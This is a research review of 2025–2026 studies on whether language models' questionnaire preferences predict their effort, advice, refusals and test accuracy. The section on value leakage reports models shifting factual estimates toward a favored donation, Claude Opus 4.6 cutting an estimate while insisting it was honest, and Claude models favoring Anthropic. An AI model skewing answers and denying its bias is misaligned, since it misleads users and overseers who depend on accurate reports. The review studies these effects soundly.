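*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) began by repeating the questionnaire with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four domains: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4% over the 28 combinations of model and domain, with a low of 88.9%. Developers presumably didn't intend some of the preferences in the rankings. According to a post about the experiment, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe.

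Some of that accuracy comes from choices that are easy to predict. In three of the domains, each outcome specifies a number of lives, and the models nearly always preferred a larger number. Accuracy was lowest (92.1%) for policies, which have no such number to compare.

The researchers then used the outcomes as incentives. In one task, they told a model that it was entering an essay competition and that, if its essay won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The essay was on an unrelated topic, such as whether cities should replace street parking with bike lanes. Each model wrote on the same topic twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. The other tasks were grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three other models judged each pair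 of texts without seeing the outcomes, and could declare a tie.

If the utilities worked as incentives, the models would write better for the outcomes they ranked higher. They didn't:

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won, ties excluded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome, low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort, no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
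| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The lower three rows are controls. The plea for effort beat the plain prompt, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. High-utility outcomes did no better than the plain prompt (48.6%), and the plea's result shows that this wasn't because the models were already at their limit. In the harm condition, winning would fund something like research on bioweapons that target ethnic groups. Zhou and Ackerman discarded outright refusals, and the remaining texts were still worse, which suggests that the models processed the sentence about the sponsor.

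Essay length followed the same pattern. On average, the plea made essays 17 words longer, harmful outcomes made them 15 words shorter, and a high-utility outcome added 0.3 words. Letting the models reason before writing didn't produce an effect either.

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for high-utility outcomes, but the experiment could have missed a small one. The judges declared a tie in over half of the 8,400 pairs, which left about 138 decided pairs per combination. With the researchers' correction for making 28 comparisons, high-utility outcomes would have had to win about 63% of those pairs to show a reliable advantage. The pooled result is more informative, and its confidence interval rules out an average win rate above about 54%. The utilities might therefore have a slight influence on quality, but far less than asking the model to try harder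 does.

A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't reliably increase the win rate. The win rate reached 57.3% in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, but the post attributes this entirely to policies. The models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked very low, as they did for harmful outcomes, and no better than usual for policies they ranked high.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings don't act as incentives, and suggest that seemingly misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports the first claim well, at least for writing. It tests the second less directly, because the high and low outcomes differed in how many lives were saved as well as whose. For every model, the three highest-ranked outcomes about religion each saved 1,000 people and the three lowest each saved one. This makes the result more striking, since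 the models wrote no better to save 1,000 people than to save one. But it also means the main comparison doesn't isolate the preferences between nationalities or religions that people found alarming. Those preferences might also cause harm through what a model chooses rather than how hard it tries.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' preferences predict the advice they give as well as their effort. The researchers, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied five leading models from two companies, which they don't name. They asked each model to compare 72 possible recipients of donations in pairs, and separately to rank 36 of them. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

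In new conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. The table shows how strongly each model's earlier preferences correlated with its advice, its refusals to give advice, and its accuracy on a reading test described below. A positive correlation in the refusal column means the model refused more often when the recipients ranked lower in its earlier preferences.

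| Model | Donation advice | Refusals to advise | Accuracy on reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 |

The advice follows the preferences almost perfectly, but the two questions were nearly the same. To measure preferences, Slama and colleagues asked which recipient "has the most positive impact on the world". Someone asked where to donate $1,000 would normally answer on that basis, so a model could match its earlier answers just by judging impact the same way twice. The result still matters for users, because a model with a bias between charities or nationalities can pass it on in its advice even if it doesn't care what happens.

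The refusals are more interesting because nobody asked the models to express anything by refusing. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts each question took, up to 100, before the model gave a usable answer. Refusing is the closest thing to a neutral option in this format, and the models used it unevenly. Three of the models nearly always called the decision personal when they refused to choose between recipients they liked (96% to 99% of refusals). For the least-liked recipients, that share fell to between 51% and 61%, and the models appealed to neutrality more often. One possible explanation is that controversial organizations both rank low on impact and trigger training to stay out of disputes, in which case the preference wouldn't be causing the refusal.

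In the reading test, the user was in a competition and would donate the prize to a named recipient if the model answered correctly. The questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Models B and C were more accurate when they preferred the recipient. Model D tended to be less accurate when it preferred the recipient, significantly so on a second set of questions. Models A and E showed no clear relationship between preference and accuracy.

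Model C's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least favorite recipients to 89.5% for its favorites, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427, despite the correlation of 0.64. The model answered the same questions for every recipient, so even a tiny effect can correlate strongly with the ranking. Before collecting the data, Slama and colleagues decided that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence that preferences generally affect performance.

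Slama and colleagues also gave the models multi-step tasks that required tools: 53 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Each model worked for its five favorite and five least favorite recipients, attempting each task five times per recipient. Preferences made no significant difference to any model's success rate. However, if the models succeeded about half the time and the attempts were independent, a difference would have needed to reach roughly 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench to be significant, so an effect as small as the one on BoolQ would not have been detected. They acknowledge that they had little statistical power, and they found no evidence that preferences matter less on complex tasks than on simple ones.

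Zhou and Ackerman switched to writing tasks because a strongly worded prompt about effort didn't raise their models' scores on tests of science, mathematics and programming. This is another reason for caution. If asking a model to try harder doesn't improve its score, the prospect of helping a preferred charity is unlikely to, even if the model cares about that charity. We don't know whether asking for more effort would have helped on GAIA or Cybench, since Slama and colleagues didn't try it.

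### Short answers and long ones

Most people use language models for answers longer than a letter or a name. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values in short and long answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo). The study used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone called Emma should disclose her health status. Earlier researchers had labeled each action with the values it serves, from a list of 301. For example, disclosure serves honesty and courage, while silence serves privacy and independence.

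In the short format, the model only picked an action. Nair and Wang then used TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates individual players from the results of team games, to estimate how strongly the model favored each value. They treated the values as players and the values behind the chosen action as the winning team. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the dilemma, with those based on its most preferred values first. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier on average scored higher.

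The two sets of scores correlated weakly. Scores from answers with 5 arguments also matched those from answers with 10 or 20 poorly, though the 10- and 20-argument scores matched each other better. Assistant training modestly improved the match between short and long answers.

Noise probably explains some of the mismatch, because it lowers the correlation between any two sets of scores. Nair and Wang measured how well repeated long answers from the same model agreed, and OLMo's agreed so little that they could hardly have matched its short answers. The two formats also measure different things, since a writer may open with the most familiar argument, or the one that leads best into the next, even when told to go by preference.

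Small models are also a poor test of the claim that values emerge with scale. Mazeika and colleagues would expect a model of this size to have less coherent preferences and to apply them less reliably. The study shows that a short questionnaire may not describe the values in a model's longer answers, but not whether this is also true of the much larger models people now use.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted only to questionnaire answers to predict how models would act in the final round of each game, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The games affected the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between the two and the environment. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. So stated preferences can give an incomplete account of behavior in games,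 where models are still making choices, as well as in essay writing.

### Preferences that affect answers uninvited

Some behavior follows a model's preferences when it shouldn't. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number, and to a bad cause otherwise. Other versions reversed the condition. Most models' estimates shifted in the direction that favored the good cause. In one version where an estimate below 40 million led to the good donation, Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate down from 54 million to 36 million while insisting that it was being honest.

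This design is quite similar to Zhou and Ackerman's, since both promise a donation that depends on the model's answer. One difference is that an estimate of giraffe spots is so uncertain that the model can change it without giving an obviously bad answer. Another is that the alternative was a bad cause. Zhou and Ackerman's models also reacted to harmful outcomes, so both results could come from an aversion to contributing to harm, which developers deliberately train into their models. If so, neither result would show that a model pursues whatever it ranks highly.

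Another experiment by Betley and colleagues is a better test of stated preferences. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient, the kind of effect Zhou and Ackerman looked for and didn't find.

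Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases they found as small and don't claim that models pursue these values in every context. In several of their tasks, they also inferred the value from the biased behavior itself. For instance, Claude models rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI. This may well show loyalty to Anthropic, but it doesn't show that a questionnaire would have predicted the bias.

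### No value behind the answers

The simplest explanation of the gap is that the rankings reflect what a model has learned about how good various outcomes are, but this knowledge doesn't motivate its behavior. The model would then use the ranking when a prompt calls for an evaluation, as when a user wants advice, but not when writing an essay about bike lanes. This explanation fits Zhou and Ackerman's main result and the near-perfect correlations for donation advice.

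It fits less well with the leisure activities, since choosing at random doesn't require the model to evaluate anything. But a model might name "hiking" more often than "taxidermy", both when asked what it likes and when asked to pick at random, simply because hiking is a more familiar answer. The steering experiments on Gemma are harder to explain away. Steering along a single direction changed both the model's choices between tasks and its willingness to carry out a request, so choices and conduct share some internal mechanism, at least in that model.

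In their post, Zhou and Ackerman treat the absence of desires as the default until someone finds evidence against it. That seems reasonable for effort, but it would be too strong a claim about behavior in general, given the refusals and the biased random picks.

### Training that overrides a preference

Slama and colleagues suggest that a real preference might exist but have little effect on behavior, because developers train models so heavily to be helpful. Similarly, a surgeon with a real dislike of a patient will usually operate just as carefully.

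For the writing tasks, the plea for effort rules out the crudest version of this idea, which is that a model always does its best, so no incentive could improve its work. A more plausible version is that training sets a usual standard of work, and a model departs from it only for reasons its training also covers, such as an explicit instruction or a risk of harm. All four rows of Zhou and Ackerman's results are compatible with this version.

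On this account, preferences should show most when several answers to the user's request are equally acceptable. The random picks and the giraffe estimates fit that prediction. Preferences should also affect behavior more in models with less training to be helpful, but there is little evidence on this. In Nair and Wang's study, assistant training slightly strengthened the link between short and long answers. If that training overrode preferences, it might have weakened the link instead. But the long answers measure how a model expresses its values, not how hard it works for them, and a model without assistant training may also follow the instructions badly. Neither Zhou and Ackerman nor Slama and colleagues compared models with different amounts of this training.

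### An incentive the model doesn't believe

A model could also care about the outcome but doubt that its essay will affect it, since real essay competitions rarely save a thousand lives. The prompt doesn't specify what happens if the essay loses, so the sponsor might fund the same thing anyway. One commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake.

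As the reply to the commenter points out, if disbelief were the whole explanation, harmful outcomes should have had no effect either, since they appeared in the same kind of competition. The reply adds that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning and much more often took the scenario at face value. The giraffe experiment also shows that some models respond to a donation that exists only in the prompt.

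Neither argument is conclusive. A model might avoid helping with bioweapons even if it thought the request was very probably fake, just as a person might refuse to press a button marked "launch" in what they assumed was a museum. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what influences it. Betley and colleagues found that Claude models kept denying a bias that was plain from their estimates. Still, writing better takes a model almost no extra effort, so one that cared about a thousand lives would have reason to try harder even if it thought the offer was probably fake. Disbelief could explain the missing effect only if the models regarded the offer as almost certainly false, or as making no difference to what the sponsor funds.
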